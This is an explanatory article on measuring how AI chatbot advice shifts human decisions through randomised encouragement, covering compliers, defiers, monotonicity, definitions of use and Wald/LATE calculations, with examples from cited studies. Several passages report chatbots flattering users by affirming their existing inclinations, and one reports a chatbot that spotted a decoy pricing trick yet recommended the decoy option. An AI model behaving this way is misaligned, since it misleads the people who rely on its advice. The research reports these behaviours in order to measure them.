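# Estimating how much AI advice shifts human decisions from randomised encouragement, and whether defiers can be ruled out

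## Why AI influence is hard to measure, and how random encouragement helps

A randomised encouragement study estimates how using something affects people when researchers cannot, or would rather not, decide who uses it. The researchers pick half of the participants at random and encourage them to use it, with a message, a payment or easier access, but everyone remains free to choose. They then compare the two halves. Statisticians and economists developed the method for drug trials and social programmes in which people did not always take what they were offered. It also suits the study of how far an AI assistant's advice changes people's decisions, because people choose for themselves whether to use an assistant.

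### Following advice without changing course

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI systems, ran a trial of AI advice in July 2025, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 UK residents each talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. They were randomly split into nine groups, eight of which discussed health, career or relationships. When researchers asked two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people in those eight groups said they had followed the advice.

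The chatbot may have changed fewer than three decisions in four, because some people who followed its advice might have done the same without it. Suppose a woman has already decided to see a doctor about her back. The chatbot tells her to see a doctor, she goes, and she truthfully reports that she followed the advice, although it didn't affect her decision. The 75% includes both people like her and people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and we can't work out the proportions from that figure alone.

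The ninth group, whose members talked about their hobbies, provides a limited comparison. The chatbot gave some advice in those chats too, and 59.5% of the group reported following it. The gap of about 16 points still does not measure the share of decisions that the advice changed, because taking up a tip about a hobby is different from asking for a pay rise. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how many people would have seen the doctor or asked for the rise unprompted. Luettgau and colleagues add that the answers were self-reported and may have been affected by faulty memory or the wish to please.

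How convincing people find AI advice may be a poor guide to how much it changes their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the chatbot far more convincing than the human advisers, yet the average donation was £25.8 after the chatbot, £28.3 after a human and £30.4 with no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the evidence for no effect at all is weak, and a modest fall in giving remains possible. One reason may be that 87% of the chatbot advisers in the chat logs affirmed what the person was already inclined to do. People who follow such advice are counted as followers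 even though their decision hasn't changed.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* that AI advice changed people's decisions, but by less than the number who followed it suggests. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a performance-based bonus, and then let them revise their choices after seeing an AI recommendation. Some 81% revised, and 95% of the revisers moved towards the recommendation. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to see either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by only about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Much of the shortfall arose because revisers typically moved about halfway to the recommendation. Everyone also saw advice before revising, so the 81% may include people who would have revised without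 it. The 37% avoids this problem because such people turn up equally in both groups.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

In both of those experiments, the researchers controlled who saw which advice. Elsewhere, people decide whether to consult an AI, and those who do differ from those who don't. The invented figures below show how this self-selection affects a comparison. Suppose a thousand employees can choose to raise their pension contributions, and half of them were planning to save more before any AI was involved. Using the AI's advice makes an employee exactly 10 percentage points more likely to raise their contributions, whether or not they were already planning to save more.

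| | Users who raised contributions | Non-users who raised contributions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already planning to save more | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 points |
| Not planning to | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 points |
| Everyone | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 points |

A researcher who has only the bottom row will report an effect four times too large, because most users were planners, who tend to raise their contributions with or without a chatbot. Analysing each row separately would fix the problem here, but a company's records rarely include what people already intended to do.

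The error can also run downwards. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, some of whom got access to an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions for them to send, edit or ignore. Newer agents and those with lower previous customer ratings used it more. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore tend to make the assistant look worse than it is.

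The kinds of people who choose to use AI vary between settings in ways that are hard to predict. In a hospital that offered patients a free chatbot before their consultation, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports use before 998 of 5,828 visits (about 17%), with higher use among younger patients, men, people in work and first-time visitors. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) reports that adopters on a retail platform were more often older, female and long-standing customers. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but it is much harder to adjust for how worried a patient was or how close a customer already was to buying.

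### Two possible decisions, one of them visible

Statisticians define what the advice changed using potential outcomes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) traces this idea to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Each person has two potential decisions, Y(1) if they use the AI's advice and Y(0) if they don't. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). For a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for taking the advised option and 0 for not taking it, the effect is 1 if the person would take the option only with the advice, −1 if they would take it only without the advice, and 0 if they would decide the same way in both cases.

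Researchers never observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. The woman with the bad back used the chatbot, so they observe her Y(1) and can only guess her Y(0). The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers can hope to learn the average difference between Y(1) and Y(0) over a group, provided they can find other people whose decisions are a fair substitute for the missing ones.

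Random encouragement supplies such people. Three letters describe the set-up:

- Z is the encouragement: 1 if the person gets it, 0 if not.
- D is use: 1 if the person uses the AI's advice, under a definition that the researchers fix beforehand, and 0 if not.
- Y is the decision that the advice may shift.

Chance alone sets Z, so in a large study the encouraged half and the other half have nearly the same mix of ages, incomes, worries and plans, and of traits no one recorded. If average decisions differ between the halves by more than chance would explain, the encouragement is the cause. That difference is the effect of encouragement, or the intention-to-treat effect (ITT). The difference in the rate of use between the halves is the first stage. In the hospital study it was 17 percentage points, because 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it and patients without the offer could not.

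People in both halves still choose whether to use the AI (D). A common mistake is to compare users with non-users anyway, perhaps only within the encouraged half, on the grounds that the study was randomised. Athey and Imbens warn against this, because randomising an offer does not make the people who accept it resemble the people who decline. In the invented table, planners would still be overrepresented among the users.

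A researcher could estimate only the effect of encouragement, which requires few further assumptions and may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to send such messages. But this estimate combines the effect of the message on chatbot use with the effect of the advice on decisions. A weak message about a very persuasive chatbot can produce the same estimate as a strong message about a weakly persuasive one. To estimate the effect of the advice itself, the researcher has to consider who responded to the message and how.

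### Four people and a pension chatbot

Suppose a pension provider has a chatbot on its website, where every member can find it. The provider sends a random half of its members a message suggesting that they ask the chatbot before they choose a fund. Four members illustrate the four possible responses.

Amira is a complier, because she has not thought of asking a chatbot and will try it only if she gets the message. Tom is an always-taker, because he asks chatbots about everything and will ask this one with or without a message. Ruth is a never-taker, because she does not discuss money with software and no message will change that. Daniel is a defier, because he will use the chatbot unless the provider encourages him to. If it does, he will suspect that it wants to steer him into an expensive fund, and he will do his own reading instead.

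Each label describes what a person would choose with a particular message and what they would choose without it, so the same person can have different labels for different messages. If the same suggestion had come from a consumer charity, Daniel might have been an always-taker. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) builds on this point with a model in which people who find value in a nudge are potential compliers, people who find disvalue in it are potential defiers, and the wording affects how many of them actually comply or defy.

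Each member either gets the message or does not, so the researcher sees only one half of the pair, and that half always fits two types.

| What the researcher sees | Who it could be |
|---|---|
| Message, used the chatbot | Amira (complier) or Tom (always-taker) |
| Message, did not use it | Ruth (never-taker) or Daniel (defier) |
| No message, used the chatbot | Tom (always-taker) or Daniel (defier) |
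| No message, did not use it | Amira (complier) or Ruth (never-taker) |

Asking members what they would have done otherwise has the same weakness as other self-reports. Sending the message later to those who missed it doesn't show what they would have done had they received it the first time, because the occasion is different and they may know more by then. If there were no Daniels, the two middle rows would each have only one interpretation: every encouraged non-user would be a never-taker, and every unencouraged user an always-taker.

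### What the standard estimate assumes

The usual method divides the effect of encouragement by the first stage to get the Wald ratio. Economists interpret this ratio as the average effect of use among compliers, called the complier effect or local average treatment effect (LATE). Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens set out this interpretation in the 1990s, and the Nobel committee cited the work when it awarded them a share of the 2021 economics prize (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*). The interpretation depends on five assumptions.

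Random assignment means that chance alone determines who gets the message. Researchers can guarantee this by running the lottery properly. If they give some groups better odds than others, they must account for that in the analysis. In Oregon's lottery for the right to apply for public health insurance, for example, the odds depended on household size.

A non-zero first stage means that the message changes the overall rate of use. Anyone with the usage logs can check it.

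No interference means that one member's message does not affect another member's use or decision. If Amira gets the message and reads the chatbot's answer aloud at lunch, colleagues in the other half also hear the advice, so comparing the halves no longer isolates the message's effect.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the message affects decisions only by changing use of the AI. It would fail if the message reminded Ruth that the deadline is on Friday and she switched funds that evening without using the chatbot. It would also fail if the message led Tom to question the chatbot more closely than he otherwise would have. Athey and Imbens call the restriction a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case, and stress that randomising has no bearing on it.

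Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers, meaning people who use the AI less because they were encouraged to use it. Athey and Imbens find this very plausible when the instrument is random assignment to a treatment, because assignment gives people more reason to take the treatment and it would be odd for many to respond by refusing. They are less sure about studies that use the random allocation of court cases to judges, since a judge who is stricter on average may still be lenient with some defendants whom a milder colleague would jail. Słoczyński and colleagues call monotonicity and exclusion "often plausible" in randomised trials, but note that monotonicity is often controversial in instrumental-variable work generally.

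For AI tools, whether defiers can be ruled out depends on the kind of encouragement. A defier would use the AI only when not encouraged. At Alibaba, agents outside the treatment group had no access to the assistant, so Ni and colleagues could reasonably treat monotonicity as satisfied by the design. If the encouragement is a message about a chatbot that everyone can already open, the design does not rule out defiers.

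### Defiance and backlash

People can react against the encouragement to use AI, which is defiance, or against the advice itself, which is backlash. Monotonicity concerns only defiance. Daniel gets the message, takes offence and never opens the chatbot, so he has no advice to accept or reject. Another member, Grace, is about to choose a share fund when she asks the chatbot, which recommends the share fund so insistently that she suspects a sales pitch and picks bonds. This is backlash because her Y(0) is the advised option and her Y(1) is not, whether she is a complier or an always-taker.

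*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) describes backlash as a shift in the opposite direction out of distrust, annoyance or perceived coercion. Like *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), it rules out backlash with one assumption and defiers with another, and neither assumption implies the other. The complier effect needs only the assumption that rules out defiers. If some compliers react as Grace did, their negative effects are included in the average. The assumption about backlash matters for a different quantity, the persuasion rate, which counts the people whom advice persuades.

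There is some evidence of both reactions to AI, though none of it is conclusive. In an experiment on recognising prejudice against disabled people, participants who received subtly prejudiced AI prompts became better at telling prejudiced scenes from neutral ones. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) attributes this to active resistance, which would make it backlash, but participants may also have learned from seeing examples of prejudice. As evidence of defiance, Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation. Participants found help from ChatGPT more threatening when it was offered unasked than when they had requested it, and those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept it. This makes Daniel's reaction plausible, although the situation was imagined and the study compared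 unrequested help with requested help, not with no offer at all.

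## Choosing the design and defining use of the advice

A researcher studying the pension chatbot could drop the encouragement and require a random half of the members to use it before they choose a fund. If everyone obeyed, the difference between the halves would be the average effect of using the chatbot, and the researcher wouldn't need to account for compliers and defiers. But people often leave a study that makes them do something slow or tedious.

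### Requiring the conversation or encouraging it

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tried both approaches in one experiment. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses data from 3,793 adults in the UK and US, split at random into four groups. One group had no AI. Another could choose to chat with "Pip", a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. The other two had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question, and for one of these groups BIT instructed Pip to prompt reflection and not to give answers.

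One question tested the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with something because one has already paid for it. Participants imagined they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that a better room at the library was free. Some had already paid a non-refundable £300 for the hotel, others a £30 deposit with £270 still to pay. Without AI, people who had paid the larger sum were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel. The gap was 16 points with the required chat and about 23 points with the optional chat, though the optional-chat gap was not significantly different from the gap without AI.

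The required chat therefore looks more effective, but it also led more people to drop out. About 94% of the no-AI group finished the experiment, compared with 83% with the optional chat, 70% with the required chat and 65% with the required reflective chat. The chatbot, Pip, took up to ten seconds to answer, and the median time to finish rose from about six minutes without AI to almost ten with either required chat.

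If people leave some groups of an experiment more than others, this differential attrition can undo the randomisation, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be alike. In BIT's final sample, 42% of the no-AI group had used a language model before, compared with 50% of the reflective group. BIT considered the measured differences between groups acceptable, but found that people who left differed clearly from those who finished, and warned that the groups might also differ in unmeasured ways.

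Lee bounds show how far attrition could have distorted a result. In this example, the completion rates are BIT's and the other figures are invented. Of 100 people without AI, 94 finish, and 47 of those (50%) keep the hotel. Of 100 people required to chat with the AI, 70 finish, and 28 of those (40%) keep it. The chat seems to reduce the share who keep the hotel by 10 percentage points.

The method assumes that anyone who would finish with the required chat would also finish without it. If so, only 70 of the 94 no-AI finishers are a fair comparison for the 70 who finished with the chat, and the other 24 would have quit if they had had to talk to Pip. Nobody knows which 24 they are, so the researcher does the sum twice:

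- If all 24 kept the hotel, removing them leaves 23 hotel-keepers among 70 people (33%), and the chat *raised* hotel-keeping by 7 points.
- If all 24 chose the library, removing them leaves 47 hotel-keepers among 70 (67%), and the chat cut hotel-keeping by 27 points.

BIT adapted this method to its own comparisons and found that, in the worst case, some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse. The worst case is unlikely because it requires the people who left to fall at one extreme of the outcome. Still, the drop from 29 to 16 points is weaker evidence than it would have been if everyone had stayed.

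Encouragement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even the group offered the optional chat had a completion rate 11 percentage points below the no-AI group's. The best protection is to measure the decision using records that exist whether or not anyone finishes a survey. For example, a pension provider has a record of which fund every member chose, including members who got irritated and closed the chat.

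A study can also require conversations and be less affected by attrition. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of about 1,500 US adults ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They randomised which tasks included a chat of two and a half to four minutes. Because everyone did some tasks with a chat and some without, a person who quit left both sides of the comparison. The researchers also paid a bonus to the half of participants whose conversations were most engaged and on topic.

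Before each chat, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They also said whether they would rather talk to the AI about this task or a later one. To give this second question real consequences, the researchers acted on one of the answers to it for a random 1% of participants. Conversations with the standard chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was no weaker in tasks for which people wanted AI help, and it was larger among people who used AI at least weekly.

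That last result matters for the choice of design because a design that requires the conversation estimates the average effect over everyone who takes part, including never-takers like Ruth. An employer considering compulsory AI consultation needs this average, but it may be a poor guide to what happens when people choose for themselves, because those who choose AI may respond to it differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's question about AI help only partly addresses this problem, since they asked people which tasks they wanted to discuss with an AI, not whether they wanted to discuss any.

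Researchers can use encouragement to estimate the effect on compliers like Amira, but not on always-takers like Tom, who use the chatbot whether or not they are encouraged. This is a limitation because the keenest users are often the people of most interest. A study that requires conversations can also measure the effect on Tom, provided he doesn't open his own chatbot when assigned to have none. BIT sensibly asked participants whether they had used a search engine or other outside help.

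Who takes up an offer of AI advice also depends on the decision. In another of BIT's questions, participants saw an arbitrary number, either 100 or 50,000, and then guessed how many babies are born in the US each day. Without AI, the larger number raised the median guess by about 24,000. The optional chat cut this to about 10,000, a much larger proportional reduction than for sunk costs. One possible reason is that more people used the chat when the question had a factual answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also keener to talk to the AI about tasks with an objectively correct answer.

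### What counts as use

When use is voluntary, the researcher has to define it. A person offered AI advice may open the chat, send a question, see the answer and follow it. Any of these steps could define use (D), and the estimated effect can change a great deal depending on which one the researcher chooses.

Suppose the pension provider messages 1,000 members and leaves another 1,000 alone. The chatbot recommends a particular low-fee share fund and explains how fees reduce savings. The decision (Y) is whether the member ends up in any low-fee fund. Because of the message, 200 more members read the chatbot's answer. Of these, 80 buy the recommended fund, 60 find shares too risky but have learnt enough about fees to move into a low-fee bond fund, and 60 change nothing. If the 140 who moved would otherwise have stayed in expensive funds, the effect of encouragement is 140 in 1,000, or 14 percentage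 points.

To get the effect of use, the researcher divides those 14 points by the first stage, which depends on the definition.

| Definition of use | Extra users per 1,000 members messaged | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 300 | 47 points |
| Sent a question | 250 | 56 points |
| Read the answer | 200 | 70 points |
| Followed the advice | 80 | 175 points |

Each of the first three estimates is correct for a different question. Opening the chat has a smaller effect than reading the answer because some people open the chat and leave without reading the answer. The last estimate, 175 percentage points, is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

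The error comes from the 60 members who read the advice, rejected it and bought bonds. The message changed their decisions, but defining use as following the advice classifies them as non-users, which breaks the exclusion restriction. The numerator then includes their changed decisions, while the denominator leaves them out. Grace, who bought bonds because the chatbot pushed shares too hard, would cause the same problem in the opposite direction.

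Defining use as "followed the advice" also builds the outcome into the definition when the decision is whether to take the advised option, because following the advice requires taking that option. The woman who had planned to see a doctor anyway would count as a user because of a decision that the chatbot did not affect.

It is better to define use as the first moment when the advice could have influenced the person, which is usually when the answer appears on the screen. Server logs can record this, but not whether anyone read the answer. Even BIT's required chat ensured only that people sent a message. If the logs record only that someone opened the chat, the researcher can use that and describe the estimate as the effect of opening it. When in doubt, the earlier step is usually safer because it leaves fewer ways for the advice to affect people whom the study counts as non-users. An early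 definition can still fail if the message changes what people do after that step. For instance, Tom might open the chat with or without the message, but ask it a question only because of the message.

### Degrees of use

Many people use an AI a little and could use it more. Angrist, Santos and Tecchio (2025), in *One Instrument, Many Treatments*, warn that recording a treatment that varies in amount as yes or no can break the exclusion restriction. In their example, winning a lottery for public health insurance may affect how many years people are covered as well as whether they are covered at all.

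The same thing could happen with the chatbot. Suppose the message leads 100 members in 1,000 to ask one question when they would have asked none, and another 100 to ask ten when they would have asked one. Suppose each of these 200 members becomes 10 percentage points more likely to change funds. Encouragement then raises the share of members who change funds by 2 points. If use means asking at least one question, the first stage is 10 points, because the members who went from one question to ten were already users. Dividing the 2 points by the first stage gives an estimated effect of 20 points, twice the true figure.

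Angrist and colleagues propose averaging the effect over everyone the instrument moves from one level of use to another. This requires knowing how many such people there are, which researchers can work out only if they can rule out some of the ways people might move. A simpler alternative is to measure use as an amount and estimate the effect per unit.

Ni and colleagues took this approach in their trial at Alibaba, which ran for four weeks in early 2024 and covered 5,940 customer service agents. They defined use as the share of an agent's daily chats in which the agent sent the AI's text, edited or not. This share averaged 29%. About 18% of agents with access never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

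Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Going from no use to use in every chat raised them by an estimated 0.184 points. Few agents made that change, so the estimate is better read as a rate of roughly 0.018 points for each additional tenth of an agent's chats. This rate assumes that every additional tenth has the same effect. The estimate also gives more weight to agents who used the assistant more. The fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings used it in 39% of chats, and the top fifth in 18%. Ni and colleagues report that ratings rose for the lowest group and fell for the top group, a difference that the average doesn't show.

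Their definition has the same weakness as "followed the advice", in a milder form. An agent who reads the AI's diagnosis, sees what is wrong with the order and types her own reply counts as a non-user in that chat. If such reading helps, the estimated effect of use will be too large. Ni and colleagues checked the agents who never sent a suggestion and found that access had no significant effect on their main results. This is reassuring about agents who ignored the assistant altogether, but less informative about those who sent some suggestions and only read others.

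Defining use by a threshold can lose even more information than defining it by a share. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In each game, the whole group had the same kind of AI help available: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that acted for the player. Players chose on each turn whether to use it. The researchers counted anyone who made at least one proposal with the AI's help as a user. By this measure, 72% used the adviser, 62% the coach and 65% the delegate.

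For the delegate, access raised a player's gains by 0.028 on a scale where 1 is the most anyone could have gained. Dividing by the 65% gives 0.043. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The division is also doubtful because a player who let the AI handle a single proposal counts the same as one who let it handle all of them, and a player who used it only to answer other people's offers counts as a non-user.

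There is also interference between the players. When one player's delegate makes a generous offer, the other two benefit whether or not they use the AI, and trades proposed by hand created more value in the delegate games than in the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the 0.043 as a mixture of the effects of a player's own use and the other players' use. Their figures for play without AI came from an earlier study, so access to AI was not randomised, and the estimated effect of access depends on the two sets of players being alike. In settings like this, it would be better to randomise whole groups between AI and no AI and report the effect on the group.

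### Use inferred from memory

When researchers have no logs, they may ask people afterwards what they saw. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, did this as a check on an experiment with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants read about a political campaign that planned to contact people through either human campaigners or a chatbot, and then rated the idea without talking to an AI themselves. Americans rated contact by AI 0.58 points less acceptable than contact by humans on a seven-point scale.

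At the end of the survey, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked respondents what the description had said. In the US, 95% of those who had read about a chatbot remembered correctly, but only 65% of those who had read about a human did. The researchers then estimated the effect among people who registered the description, treating anyone who could not remember it as not having received it. This increased the estimated gap in acceptability from 0.58 to 0.92.

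Most of that growth may come from forgetting. Someone can read about a human campaigner, approve of the idea and forget the detail twenty questions later. The description affected that person's rating, but the calculation counts them as unexposed, which makes the first stage too small and the estimate too large. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call their coding conservative, but here it raises the estimate. Their main results don't depend on this coding, because they compare people by the description they were randomly assigned. In a study of AI advice, recall would be an even weaker basis for D, since people who liked the advice may remember it better than people who ignored it.

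### An outcome for people who never asked

Whether someone "agreed with the AI" is a difficult outcome to measure for people who never asked it for advice. Ruth bought a bond fund without asking, so to say whether she agreed, the researcher has to know what the AI would have told her. The same is true of every other non-user in both halves of the study. Measuring agreement only among users would bring back the comparison of self-selected people that the randomisation was meant to avoid.

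Agreement may also arise because the AI sides with the person. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the considerations that the standard chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do, yet the conversations moved people away from those inclinations. Someone who counted agreement would probably have found a lot of it and wrongly concluded that the chatbot reinforced people's inclinations.

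One solution is to choose an outcome that is defined without reference to the advice, so that everyone has a value for it, such as the fees a member pays or whether the member picks a low-fee fund. However, opposite effects can then cancel out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, talking to the standard chatbot lowered choices by 0.11 standard deviations among people who were leaning towards a higher choice and raised them by 0.10 among people who were leaning lower. The overall average would be close to zero, and a researcher who had not recorded the leanings could have concluded that the conversations had no effect. Asking people which way they are leaning before the encouragement goes out avoids this, although the question may itself prompt people to think harder, in both the encouraged and unencouraged groups.

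If the researcher does want to measure movement towards the advice, there are several ways to make the advice known for everyone:

- **Give everyone the same advice.** The provider can instruct its chatbot to recommend one fund to any member who asks. The outcome is then whether the member buys that fund, which is as clear for Ruth as for Amira. The cost is that real chatbots tailor their answers.
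- **Randomise the advice.** The chatbot can recommend one of two funds, with chance deciding which one each member would hear about. The South Korean pension experiment did something similar with its aggressive and cautious portfolios.
- **Generate the advice in advance.** Before the encouragement goes out, the researcher can send the AI a standard question containing each member's details and store the reply. Members see an answer only if they ask, but the researcher has one on file for everybody.

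Conlon and Schwardmann's materials suggest that stored replies can be a fair substitute for real conversations. They wrote 60 standard opening messages, one for each combination of task and leaning, and recorded the models' replies. Participants started from the same messages, and only 14% edited them before sending. The standard chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration in its first reply if that consideration supported the person's leaning. Over whole conversations the difference was 29 points, so most of the slant was already present in the first reply. But participants sent between four and five messages on average, and a stored reply can't capture the later exchanges. Sending the standard question several times would show whether the recommendation is stable, and the study needs to use the same version of the model throughout.

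Researchers should read the advice as well as store it. In one of BIT's tests, participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap online subscription by about 10 percentage points among participants without AI and by about 30 among those required to chat with the AI. BIT's trials of Pip suggested a reason. Without the decoy, Pip sometimes warned that the combined subscription was a pricing trick. With the decoy, it could identify the trick and then recommend the combined subscription anyway. A researcher who assumed that Pip always advised against the bias would have misread the result as people defying good advice.

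### Matching the question to the estimate

The choice of design, definition of use and outcome depends on the research question. For each question, the table lists the estimand (the quantity that answers it) and the records required.

| Question | Estimand | Whom it describes | What the researcher must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does offering or promoting the AI do to decisions? | Effect of encouragement (ITT) | Everyone in the study | Each person's encouragement and decision |
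| What does using the AI do to decisions? | Complier effect (LATE), if there are no defiers | People who use the AI because of the encouragement | The same, plus use in both halves, under a definition fixed beforehand |
| How often does the advice persuade people? | Persuasion rate | People who would not take the advised option without the advice | The same, plus what the AI advised or would have advised each person |
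| What would happen if everyone had to consult the AI? | Average effect of a required conversation | Everyone in the study, if few people leave | Each person's assigned condition and decision, and who left each group |

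## Computing the effect on the people whom the encouragement moved

A researcher needs four averages to estimate the complier effect: the rate of use and the average decision in each half of the study. Suppose the pension provider's message raises the share of members who use the chatbot from 10% to 30%, and the share who choose a low-fee fund from 38% to 42%. The effect of encouragement is 4 percentage points and the first stage is 20 points. The Wald ratio is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, so using the chatbot makes a complier 20 points more likely to choose a low-fee fund.

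Economists used this kind of division decades before anyone applied it to compliers. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates it with a fish market, where storms at sea raised the log price of whiting by 0.34 and lowered the log quantity sold by 0.36. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives about −1.1, an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to the price.

Textbooks usually assumed that the effect was the same for everyone, in which case the ratio equals that effect. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that when the effect varies from person to person, the ratio is the average effect among compliers. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (published in a journal in 1996), examined the assumptions more closely and worked out what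 happens when they fail.

### Why the division works

Let c, a, n and f be the shares of compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers among the members. Under the exclusion restriction, each member's decision is Y(1) if they use the chatbot and Y(0) if they don't, whether or not they got the message.

| Type | Share | Decision without the message | Decision with the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
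| Complier (Amira) | c | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y(1) − Y(0) |
| Always-taker (Tom) | a | Y(1) | Y(1) | 0 |
| Never-taker (Ruth) | n | Y(0) | Y(0) | 0 |
| Defier (Daniel) | f | Y(1) | Y(0) | −[Y(1) − Y(0)] |

The proof takes five steps:

1. Random assignment gives both halves the same mix of types, apart from chance. The effect of encouragement is therefore the average change across all members: ITT = c × (compliers' average change) + a × (always-takers') + n × (never-takers') + f × (defiers').
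2. The exclusion restriction makes the always-takers' and never-takers' changes zero. That leaves ITT = c × (average effect of use among compliers) − f × (average effect of use among defiers).
3. Monotonicity means that f = 0, so ITT = c × (average effect of use among compliers).
4. With the message, compliers and always-takers use the chatbot, a share of c + a. Without it, always-takers and defiers do, a share of a + f. The first stage is the difference, c − f, which equals c when there are no defiers.
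5. Dividing the result of step 3 by c gives the average effect of use among compliers. This requires c to be above zero, because nobody can divide by a first stage of nothing.

Tom and Ruth drop out of the ratio because people like them are equally common in both halves and decide the same way in each. The exclusion restriction also matters for Amira, because if the message also changed her decision other than through the chatbot, the ratio would include that change in the chatbot's estimated effect. Monotonicity removes Daniel from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. A later section gives the formula that includes him.

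Imbens and Angrist also covered the simpler case in which nobody can use the treatment without the encouragement. That rules out always-takers and defiers, so everyone who uses the treatment is a complier, and the ratio is the average effect on the people who use it.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice* is an example of this simpler case. In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, began randomising access to a medical chatbot among patients who booked appointments online. Selected patients received a personal link as soon as they booked, on average about a day before the visit, and a separate message encouraging them to use it. The link expired after the visit. Patients without a link could not open the chatbot, but they could have consulted a different one, which the next section discusses.

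The researchers randomly split 179 doctors into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. They then randomly offered the chatbot to half of the patients who booked with exposed doctors, and to none of those who booked with unexposed doctors. This produced three groups of completed visits: 5,828 with exposed doctors and the offer, 5,838 with exposed doctors but no offer, and 6,010 with unexposed doctors.

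Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the offer. It cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which they had the offer, so the complier effects are:

- prescriptions: −4.6 ÷ 0.17 = about −27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −34 to −19
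- diagnostic tests: 2.7 ÷ 0.17 = about 16 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 25

In this study, the patient and doctor reach the outcome together. The chatbot advised only the patient, but 81% of the users who answered a survey said they had told the doctor about it.

The researchers used the second layer of randomisation to test for interference. Doctors who kept hearing about the side effects of antibiotics might have begun to prescribe fewer to everyone, including the comparison patients, which would make the estimates too small. The researchers compared exposed doctors' patients who hadn't received the offer with the patients of unexposed doctors, and found no statistically significant differences in prescribing, testing or return visits. This is reassuring about the experiment, but it doesn't show that doctors would carry on as before if most patients arrived with AI advice, because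 only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' booked patients had used the chatbot.

Some patients came more than once and could have had the offer at one visit but not at another. If they remembered the advice, it could have affected a later visit in the comparison group. When the researchers kept only each patient's first visit during the experiment, the effect of the offer was −3.7 points for prescriptions and +3.6 points for tests, so the main findings held.

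To find out whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged tests and medicines, the researchers searched 1,192 logged exchanges for mentions of them, then had GPT-4o classify whether each reply recommended the test or medicine and whether it gave any warning. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of general medication, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It mostly raised these subjects unprompted, with medication coming up in 59% of its replies but only 11% of patients' messages.

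Prescriptions and tests therefore both changed in the direction the chatbot advised. Without the logs, a reader would know that the chatbot reduced prescribing but not whether patients had followed its advice or reacted against it.

### Adding covariates

Most published studies report this calculation as two-stage least squares. The first stage uses a regression to predict each person's use from the encouragement, and the second regresses the decision on predicted use. In the hospital, with no other variables in the regressions, predicted use is 0.171 for every visit with the offer and 0 for every visit without it. The coefficient on predicted use is then the difference in prescribing between the two groups divided by 0.171, which is the Wald ratio.

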